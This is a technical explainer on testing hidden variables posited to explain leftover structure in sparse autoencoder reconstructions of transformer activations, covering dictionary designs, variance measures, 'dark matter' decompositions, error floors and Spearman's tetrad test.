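# Testing hidden variables posited to explain leftover structure in neural network activations

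## Activations, hidden variables and sparse dictionaries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what it computes. They usually describe those numbers with variables that a person can understand, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. No such description fits exactly. If the part left unexplained has a pattern, a researcher may propose another variable, one that nobody has observed directly, to account for it. Researchers can then test whether that variable is real, but the available tests support claims of very different strength.

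The networks studied are mostly transformers, the kind behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their outputs to it. Whatever a sublayer adds stays in the sum until a later sublayer cancels it. Researchers can record activations in the residual stream or at the output of either sublayer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded them at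 all three places in two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

The residual of an activation is what remains after a researcher subtracts an explanation from it. Despite its name, the residual stream is the network's full working signal, not a remainder of this kind.

### Activations as sums

Most work in this area rests on an assumption about the make-up of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it as follows: each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. With a term for whatever the sum misses, this becomes

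$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_k w_k + r$$

where $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ is a single number giving the value of feature $i$ on this input, $w_i$ is that feature's direction, the same on every input, and $r$ is the residual. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, include such a term to allow for "unmodeled structure or noise". Which of the two it is matters a great deal, and the equation leaves it open.

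The model is linear only in how the value $f_i$ enters the activation, which is by multiplication and addition. The value itself may depend on the text in a very complicated way, as it would if it represented whether a passage is sarcastic. Early evidence for the model came from word embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent single words, where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*.

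Elhage and colleagues found the word "feature" hard to define. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They settled loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For testing, a feature can be defined more simply as a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it.

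In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps its own appear faintly present. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings. In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features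 as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition does not guarantee that every feature is represented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a toy model with a range in which directions already overlap but some features are still missing, so a property of the text need not be represented anywhere in the activation.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber dimensions, principal component analysis and similar methods cannot separate them, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a much longer list of directions, its dictionary, from recorded activations of the network under study. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define it in two steps, which with $z$ for the intermediate result are

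$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Sae}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder first compares the activation with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which works as a template, and scores the match. The rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The result is $z$, a long vector whose entries are the values of the latents, the SAE's units. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of the activation. On average, between 80 and 320 latents were active per token, depending on the setting.

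Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)\|^2 + S(z)$$

The dictionary leaves a residual, $x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$, and the loss includes its squared length. $S(z)$ is a penalty for using latents, and SAE designs differ mainly in this penalty and in the rule $\sigma$. Suppose four latents have scores of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1 on some token.

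- **L1.** The original recipe replaces negative scores with zero (the ReLU function) and makes the cost proportional to the sum of what is left, here 7.3. This cost falls whenever the values shrink, even if just as many latents stay active, so training pushes the values below their proper size.
- **TopK.** Here there is no cost term. The rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with $k = 1$ only the 5 survives. Every token gets the same number of active latents, whatever its content.
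- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold. With every threshold at 1, the 5 and the 2 pass through unchanged and the 0.3 becomes zero. The cost is proportional to the number of active latents, called L0 and here equal to 2, and that number can vary from token to token.

Shi and colleagues distinguish the SAE's latents from the features of the network it describes, because a match between the two is what a researcher hopes to establish. Researchers choose the number of latents before training the SAE, so it doesn't indicate how many features the network has.

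### How much is left over

The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is the average squared length of the residual, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their own mean:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

An SAE that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0, while one that reconstructed every activation exactly would have an FVU of 0 and an $R^2$ of 1.

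If four activations are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their mean is (0, 0), and their squared distances from it are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which average 5. If an SAE returns the first two exactly but gives (0, 0) for the other two, its squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The FVU is then 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the $R^2$ is 0.9. The $R^2$ is high even though the SAE captures none of the variation in the second coordinate and does no better than guessing the mean on half of the inputs.

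In the same example, $R^2$ is 1 for one coordinate and 0 for the other, so averaging across coordinates gives 0.5 rather than 0.9. Engels and colleagues report this kind of average when they predict residual vectors from activations, and Shi and colleagues caution against reading it as a share of the total variance.

### Positing a hidden variable

Suppose now that the residuals of some dictionary do not look like noise. On certain stretches of text they all lean the same way. To posit a hidden variable is to claim that one unobserved quantity, varying across inputs, accounts for part of the residual:

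$$x - \mathrm{Sae}(x) = u\,v + r'$$

where $u$ is the value of the posited variable on the input, $v$ is a fixed direction and $r'$ is the residual that still remains.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the variable $u$ records whether a token lies inside quoted speech. In the sentence *She said, "The boat leaves at six," and sat down*, $u$ would be 1 from *The* to *six* and 0 elsewhere. The word *boat* looks the same inside a quotation and outside one, so the network would have to detect the opening mark and carry that information forward. Doing so would help it predict when a closing mark is due. A sparse dictionary might plausibly miss such a variable, because a latent for it would be active over long runs of tokens and would add to the sparsity penalty on every one.

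A variable like this can be real and still barely affect the scores. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and the dictionary leaves 20 of it unexplained. A tenth of all tokens are inside quotations, and this shifts their residual by 4 units along $v$. If the variable is unrelated to the rest of the residual, it contributes a variance of $4^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.44$. Adding it to the explanation lowers the FVU from 0.20 to about 0.186.

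The candidate also has a numerical part and a verbal part, and one can be right while the other is wrong. The numerical part is that there is a $u$ with these values, along this $v$, and the verbal part is that $u$ tracks quotation. The numerical part could be right even if $u$ tracks something else, which might be dialogue in novels, with or without quotation marks, or just short informal sentences.

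### Six strengths of claim

The statement "the network has a quoted-speech variable" could mean a good many things. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features at six levels, which in plain words are these:

1. **Encoded.** Some procedure that reads the activation predicts the variable better than a procedure that ignores it.
2. **Readable.** A reader of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the variable's value to within a stated error.
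3. **Correctly identified.** The method has found the network's own direction for the variable, up to order, sign and scale.
4. **Able to replace the original.** The network behaves the same when the reconstruction takes the place of the activation.
5. **Causally used.** Changing the variable inside the network changes its behaviour, by the route that the claim specifies.
6. **Able to predict new counterfactuals.** The account correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in building it.

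The levels are ordered by increasing detail, but Shi and colleagues state explicitly that they do not always imply one another. Quoted speech can pass at any level and fail at the next.

If a classifier predicts quotation status from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.1, the activations encode the variable, at least statistically, but too weakly for anyone to tell whether a given token is inside a quotation. The score also depends on the kind of predictor used. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two features share a single dimension with opposite signs. Suppose the features are quoted speech and computer code, each present independently with probability $p$, so that the activation is 1 for quotation, −1 for code, and 0 for neither or both. A linear predictor cannot exceed an $R^2$ of 1/2 for quotation, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in the activation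 comes from code. A nonlinear predictor that treats positive values as quotation and negative ones as code is wrong only when both are present. Its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05. A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

Even a linear reader that succeeds almost perfectly may use a different direction from the one along which the network stores quotation status. A reader fitted to fiction could get the right answers by relying on first-person pronouns and exclamations, which go with dialogue. Good reconstruction does not guard against this sort of mistake, because quite different sets of variables can fit the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, then trained SAEs with exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When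 all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8). Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of them on the same data. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, TopK recovered only 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent features.

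A replacement needs the right value on each token as well as the right direction. The dictionary might contain the quoted-speech direction but attach it to a latent that stays at zero during quoted speech. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Bal (2026) in which this happened. Of 22 features whose directions the dictionary matched closely, 2 had a latent that was never active when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, the number rose as high as 17.

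He and colleagues also substitute the reconstruction for the activation during the forward pass and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This result doesn't always track the FVU. When they allowed more active latents per token, the model's predictions generally improved even though the variance explained hardly changed.

If the dictionary plus the quoted-speech variable preserves the network's behaviour, the dictionary alone might have preserved it too, because the network may never use the variable. A direction can have high variance and still have little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues (2024), in work that Shi and colleagues review, found a high-variance direction around which an ordinary SAE had placed 593 latents, but swapping in values from other inputs along that direction, after the first token, barely changed the output. Being able to read a variable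 from the activations doesn't show that the network uses it either. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that suitable one-layer networks with random weights already make every combination of the form "A and B" readable from their activations, without any training that could have put those combinations to use. Testing for causal use requires an intervention, which here means switching $u$ on in the middle of ordinary narration and checking whether a closing quotation mark becomes more likely.

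Even if it does, the explanation could still be wrong, since pushing along $v$ might raise the probability of all punctuation, or act through a general representation of someone talking. Getting the same outputs from a simplified copy of the network doesn't confirm the explanation either. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built to trace a language model's computations reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt, but only because they add the residuals back in, so it would match however little the named variables explained. A correct account of quoted speech should predict new cases without refitting. Deleting the opening mark should turn $u$ off. When one speaker quotes another, $u$ should stay on after the inner quotation closes. If the network carries the information forward from the opening mark by attention, blocking that attention should remove the effect.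 If $u$ went off at the end of the inner quotation, the intervention result would still hold, but the explanation would need revision.

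## Telling structure from noise in what a dictionary leaves out

A variable such as quoted speech is worth positing only if the residual has some structure for it to explain. In one sense, though, every residual is perfectly structured, because an SAE always gives the same reconstruction for the same activation. The residual $e = x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$ is therefore a fixed function of the activation, and anyone with the SAE can predict it exactly from the activation.

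Structure therefore has to mean something narrower: a stated class of predictors does better than a stated baseline. A researcher chooses a class, such as all linear maps, and fits its best member $\hat g$ on some inputs. The researcher then compares its errors on held-out inputs with those of a baseline $g_0$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e - \hat g(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|e - g_0(x)\|^2}$$

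A score of 0 means the predictor does no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means it predicts every residual exactly. If the baseline is the average residual, the score is the ordinary $R^2$. Noise is whatever the chosen class of predictors fails to predict, so some of it may count as structure under a richer class.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Engels and colleagues predicted the length of the residual on each token for dictionaries in Gemma-2-9B. In most layers, a linear function of the full activation predicted it much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's loss did. In the first few layers, token identity predicted it better than the activation did. If they had compared the activation only with the average, they would have found apparent structure in those early layers that mostly reflects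 which tokens are hard to reconstruct.

Gurnee (2024) found that replacing a model's activations with their SAE reconstructions harms the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, which made the residuals look peculiar. In follow-up work that Engels and colleagues cite, this gap disappeared when the random displacement pointed along the difference between two real activations.

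### Predicting residuals with a linear map

In October 2024, Engels and colleagues published the measurement that started this line of work, and it later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They called the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter" and tried to predict it with linear regression. Their dictionaries came from two public collections released that year, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted each regression on a random 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and scored it on the other 97,000.

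One regression predicts the squared length of the residual as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Although squaring is not linear, such a prediction can be exact for a sum of perpendicular directions whose features are either off or at one fixed value. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 3 and 2 when present. The vectors (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2) have squared lengths of 9, 4 and 13, which are also the sums we get by multiplying the first entry by 3 and the second by 2. The regression should therefore work well if the residual is made of sparse features that the dictionary lacks. Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 70–95% across widths, sparsity levels, layers and models, although in their layer-by-layer results $R^2$ starts low in the first few layers and falls steeply in the last few.

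The other regression predicts the residual vector, $e \approx Bx$, with a full matrix $B$ and an offset. Its $R^2$, averaged over coordinates, ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as dictionaries became wider or used more latents per token. Engels and colleagues round this to "about half" of the error vector, though an $R^2$ averaged over coordinates is not a share of the total variance.

A high score would not show which variable is responsible, and a particular variable could be present even if the score were low. In the earlier example, quoted speech contributed 1.44 of the residual variance of 20, so a linear map that captured only quoted speech would have a total $R^2$ of about 0.07.

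The test was also fairly easy, because Engels and colleagues drew the test activations at random from the same 300 passages as the training activations. The training set contained 61% of all tokens, so about 85% of test tokens were right next to at least one training token. The scores therefore measure performance on new tokens from passages partly seen in training. Splitting the data by document would make the test stricter.

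### Predictable without being missing

Engels and colleagues suggest that these results arise because residuals consist largely of linear features the dictionary has not yet learned. Two extreme dictionaries show how much this inference depends on assumptions.

If a dictionary always outputs zero, the residual is the whole activation $x$, and a linear map from $x$ predicts it perfectly. This dictionary misses every feature, but the $R^2$ would be 1 even if the activations were random noise. A dictionary that outputs $0.9x$ leaves a residual of $0.1x$, which a linear map also predicts perfectly. No variable is missing in this case, because the dictionary only makes every value 10% too small.

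Predicting the squared length doesn't separate the two cases either. The squared length of $0.1x$ is a hundredth of that of $x$, and Engels and colleagues found that a linear function predicts the squared length of real activations almost perfectly. If a dictionary acts as a linear map $M$, its residual is $(I - M)x$, which is fully predictable from $x$ whether $M$ deletes a direction or only shrinks it.

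The L1 penalty encourages an SAE to return values that are too small, which researchers call shrinkage. For a single latent whose proper value is $a$, L1 training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the value the latent returns. For any $a$ above $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the latent returns 4.8. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are less prone to shrinkage.

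Engels and colleagues checked whether shrinkage explained their result, since Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the linear map had only been undoing a uniform shrinkage, its predictions would have pointed the same way as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1. The cosine was about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the whole explanation, but not uneven shrinkage. For example, suppose two perpendicular features have the values 7 and 4, and the dictionary returns 7 and 2. The reconstruction is about 10% shorter than the activation, and the residual (0, 2) has a cosine of 0.50 with the activation, even though the dictionary contains both features.

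*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports a more informative measure, $\gamma$, the number by which all reconstructions should be divided to bring them closest to the activations. For a dictionary that returns $0.9x$, $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the example with 7 and 2, it is about 0.93. If the dictionary lacked the second feature and returned (7, 0), $\gamma$ would be exactly 1, even though the reconstruction would be 13% too short. So a short reconstruction isn't enough to show shrinkage, because a missing feature also shortens it. The paper reports $\gamma$ close to 1 for its own dictionaries and for Gemma Scope's. Shrinkage is therefore probably a minor part of the linear result, although values that are too small for some latents and too large for others could still cancel out.

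### Four parts of the unexplained variance

Adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction gives a second version of the FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \mathrm{Sae}(x) + Bx\big)$$

This is the share of the activation's variance that neither the dictionary nor the linear map explains. In the middle layers, Engels and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents per token stayed the same. The total FVU fell, but towards a limit above zero. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they fitted it as

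$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The formula gives about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a dictionary 64 times as wide.

They used the two trends to divide the unexplained variance into four parts. For example, suppose the linear map lowers the FVU of the dictionary with 16,384 latents from 0.31 to 0.16, which fits their report that the linear and nonlinear parts of its residual were about equal.

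- **Absent features** are the part that the fitted curve predicts a wide enough dictionary would remove, here 0.31 − 0.19 = 0.12.
- **Linear error** is the part that would remain at any width but that the linear map can predict, here 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.03.
- **Nonlinear error** is the remaining 0.16.
- **Encoder error** is a thin slice of the nonlinear error that disappears if a better procedure chooses the latents and their values.

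In the experiments on the residual itself, "linear error" means everything the linear map predicts, including absent features. Absent features are thought to be in this part because it is the only part that shrinks as dictionaries grow, so newly learned features must come from it. That inference depends on the nonlinear part staying constant beyond the widths measured. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as width increased, though they had few dictionaries for those layers.

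They also proposed that the residual has three parts: features with no latent, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and error the SAE introduces when it sets its latents' values. To test whether their method could tell these apart, they made artificial activations out of SAE reconstructions and passed them through the SAE again. They switched off some latents to imitate missing features, and added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate a dense component or to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated amounts correlated with the true ones at 0.98 and 0.90.

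The method failed on a different artificial case. Engels and colleagues added up 100,000 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions and simulated a dictionary by leaving some out. They added no noise, so the part left over after the linear map should have stayed flat as they removed more features, but it rose and then fell. They suspect that random vectors lack some structure that real features have.

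Overlap between directions can produce nonlinear error even when all features are linear. Take again the case where quoted speech and computer code share one dimension with opposite signs, each present on 5% of tokens. Suppose a dictionary returns every positive value exactly and zero for every negative one, so that it misses only code, which is a linear feature. The best linear prediction of the residual from the activation has an $R^2$ of only 0.52, because quotation accounts for half of the activation's variance. Almost half of the missing linear feature would therefore count as nonlinear error.

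Engels and colleagues found that, across 329 SAEs, a linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the linear error noticeably better than that of the nonlinear error. They also trained one new SAE on each component of a single dictionary's residual, using about 100 million tokens. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, about 54% for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. A language model that read descriptions of the latents predicted where they would be active about 5 percentage points better for the linear component. Both differences between the new SAEs are in the expected direction, but they are small.

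Leaving out the nonlinear error makes the network's predictions worse, so it isn't harmless noise. When Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear errors back to the reconstruction one at a time during the forward pass, each reduced next-token prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more.

The nonlinear error was also hard to remove. Gradient pursuit keeps the dictionary's directions and the number of active latents, but searches again on every token for the best latents and values. It lowered the total FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier in the network helped a little. A regression on SAE reconstructions of the layer 19 residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs that feed into layer 20 predicted 6–10% of the whole residual and 4–14% of its nonlinear part. The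 layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear part, but this result is less significant than it appears because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting that same reconstruction.

### The same measurement on clinical text

If linear error consists mainly of features the dictionary was too small to include, a dictionary trained on a single subject should leave less of it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this in August 2025. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 195,000 medical examination questions and research abstracts, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance across sparsity levels. In Gemma-2-9B, linear maps predicted the size and direction of the medical SAEs' residuals less well than those of the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

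This supports the idea that part of the linear error in general-purpose dictionaries is learnable structure, at least for one kind of text. Part of the advantage may come from the text's uniform format rather than its medical content. Training also used 49 million tokens from a corpus of about 50 million, so it can have left little of the corpus unseen.

O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. But their measurements seem less favourable, since $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ was higher for the medical SAEs. It is a share of the activation's variance, not the residual's, so a higher value on the same activations means that the nonlinear error itself grew. In a hypothetical case, the total FVU falls from 0.35 to 0.20 while the nonlinear part rises from 0.15 to 0.17, so the linear part shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03. The medical SAEs may have latents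 for more of the linear structure but set their values less accurately.

### Several quantities called dark matter

Shi and colleagues distinguish three quantities called "dark matter", and not all published figures for it measure variance. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the activation variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Engels and colleagues fitted a limit of 0.186, which is also a share of variance, but an extrapolated one.

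Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer network with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a sublayer's output from its input. They added the residuals back in as separate error nodes in a graph of the computation. Weighted by strength, 61% of the paths from input to output avoided every error node. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged the explanation satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

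The figures of 35% of variance, 39% of weighted paths and three quarters of prompts cannot be converted into one another. Even two scores from the same graphs can change by very different amounts. When Ameisen and colleagues switched from single-layer transcoders to ones that write to many layers, the path score rose from 0.37 to 0.61, while a related score based on single links rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. The average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so each path had fewer chances to pass through an error node.

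### Why the error stops falling

The fitted limit of 0.186 is an example of an error floor. Gao and colleagues (2024) first described one in a study of SAEs on GPT-4. As Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, state their law, the reconstruction error for $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active per token, is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by $\alpha$, while the floor $B(k)$ does not depend on width. Researchers estimate the floor by extending a fitted curve beyond the widths they have trained, so nobody has observed it directly. Shi and colleagues stress that it is not a proven minimum for every method. Ordinary training problems can also keep the error high. For instance, some latents never become active, which makes the dictionary effectively narrower than its nominal width.

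A sparsity penalty can by itself put a floor on a dictionary's reconstruction error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses ideal dictionaries under an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of latent value. Once every residual has length at most $\lambda$, adding latents to an optimal dictionary cannot lower the loss, so even an unlimited dictionary may leave a residual of length $\lambda$ on every token.

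A dictionary of fixed size can leave out more than that, including a whole variable. Dorrell derives a condition that any such omission must satisfy. For every latent, the negative of the cosine between its direction and the omitted variable's direction must lie within a certain range. This range runs from the lowest to the highest value the variable takes while that latent is off, with each value measured from the variable's mean, divided by its variance and multiplied by $\lambda$. Quoted speech shifted the residual by 4 units on a tenth of tokens, so this variable is −0.4 or 3.6 when measured from its mean, and its variance is 1.44. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and every latent is off on some tokens inside quotations and on some outside, the variable can stay out only if no latent's direction has a cosine above about 0.14 with its own. A stronger penalty loosens this limit. By contrast, a dictionary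 with a latent for dogs cannot stably leave out a feature for labradors, which are present only when dogs are. The optimal solution mixes the labrador direction into the dog latent, however different the two directions are. Structure in a residual can therefore come from the objective even when training succeeds. However, the analysis covers only ideal L1 dictionaries, and the floor also appears with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

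Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain a dense component, such as Gaussian noise. As a control, described by Shi and colleagues, they trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2-small activations. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the SAE's width, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. Doubling the width therefore removed about 3% of the error on Gaussian data and 16% on real activations. If real activations contained such a component, its contribution to the error would look much like a constant.

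A proof in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) supports this explanation. If variance is spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, a TopK code with $K$ active latents captures at most a fraction on the order of $K \log D / D$ of it. With 60 active latents and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, this bound is about 0.14, up to a constant factor.

The component's many dimensions matter here because a dense variable along one direction is a poor explanation for a floor that persists at large widths. An SAE can easily represent a single variable that is active on most tokens. For one-dimensional data and a small penalty, Dorrell shows that the best L1 dictionary needs one latent if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of all inputs, and otherwise two latents with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found such opposed pairs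 in Gemma 2, with latents active on 10–50% of tokens.

Zaher and colleagues propose curvature instead. If the possible activations form a curved surface, a few straight directions can match it only locally. For example, a tangent to a circle of radius 1 is off by about 0.02 at an angle of 0.2 radians from the point of contact. They compared 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries across all layers of the two Gemma 2 models. Among the six layers with enough different dictionary widths to estimate a floor, the floor was higher where the activations were more curved and varied locally in more independent directions (a higher intrinsic dimension).

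Because curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real layers, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly.

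Those results show that curvature can raise the error at the widths people train, but not that the error has a permanent floor. On the circle, doubling the number of latents halves the angle each one covers and cuts the gap from 0.02 to 0.005, and each further doubling shrinks it more. Shi and colleagues make the same objection, and Zaher and colleagues say they don't equate the remaining error with its limit at infinite width. On a ten-dimensional surface, though, halving the spacing in every direction takes roughly a thousand times as many latents, so slow improvement could easily look like none. Distinguishing slow improvement from a floor would take many widths at each layer, all trained equally thoroughly. Gemma Scope has three or more widths at only three layers of each model, and its training budgets vary with width.

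## Fitting a new variable to the residual

If we measure the residual $e$ and the posited variable $u$ from their averages, the one-variable explanation from earlier becomes

$$e = u\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is again the variable's direction. The remainder $\varepsilon$ now has to be noise, which involves two assumptions. It has to be unrelated to $u$, and its entries, one for each coordinate of the activation, have to be uncorrelated with one another. The covariance between any two different entries of the residual is then

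$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j) = \mathrm{Var}(u)\, v_i v_j$$

In matrix terms, the shared covariance $\mathrm{Var}(u)\,vv^\top$ has rank one, and the noise adds only to the diagonal.

If the model is right, subtracting $uv$ should also leave the entries uncorrelated, and a fresh fit on new inputs should return the same $v$, up to sign. Researchers can't observe $u$ and have to estimate it from the same entries, which makes the first prediction awkward to check. If the estimate is the projection of $e$ on $v$, the remainder is perpendicular to $v$, so its entries will be correlated even when the model is exactly right. With four entries that have equal noise and equal loadings, the covariance of each pair is minus a quarter of the noise variance. With 2,304 such entries, it is minus 1/2,304 of the noise variance, which is negligible.

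### The tetrad test

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, developed a test of the rank-one prediction in the early twentieth century. He wanted to know whether a single general ability could explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. His test needs four measurements but no estimate of the hidden variable.

Suppose $u$ has a variance of 1 and four entries of the residual have loadings (their entries in $v$) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The covariance between entries 1 and 2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and between entries 3 and 4 it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. We can split four entries into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two covariances in a split always gives the product of all four loadings, 0.096, so the three products are equal. Now add a second, unrelated variable that only entries 3 and 4 share, and that adds 0.15 to their covariance:

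| Split | One variable | With the second variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 | 0.096 |

The test does not use the variances of the entries, so some entries can be much noisier than others. If each entry has a variance of 1, the sampling error in a covariance estimated from 100 unrelated inputs is typically about 0.1, which could easily hide the difference between 0.20 and 0.35. With 100,000 inputs, the error is about 0.003. A residual with 2,304 entries contains more than a trillion sets of four, so it is more practical to fit the rank-one pattern to all the covariances at once and measure the misfit.

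Equal products don't prove that there is only one variable, as Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, pointed out in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated small variables, each with a variance of 0.001. If entry 1 is the sum of a random 80% of them, entry 2 of a random 60%, entry 3 of a random 50% and entry 4 of a random 40%, then entries 1 and 2 have about 480 variables in common, so their covariance is about 0.48. The other covariances and the three products are also almost the same as before. Many small features missing from a dictionary could therefore produce a similar pattern to one strong variable, provided that they mostly push these entries in the same direction.

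### Noise in a deterministic network

Spearman had some reason to treat his noise as independent, because a person's score on each test depends partly on luck and lapses of attention unrelated to the other tests. A network has no such source of noise. Apart from rounding, the same text always gives the same activation and so the same residual. The model's $\varepsilon$ therefore consists of other features and the dictionary's errors. Each of those features has a direction spread over many entries and so adds its own rank-one term to the covariances, which means that assuming independent noise requires an argument.

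Many small contributions to $\varepsilon$ can average out, leaving its entries nearly uncorrelated. If $\varepsilon$ is the sum of 10,000 unrelated features of equal strength with random directions, the covariances between its entries are typically only about 1% as large as the variances. But real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so a few common ones could easily dominate the sum, and many occur together.

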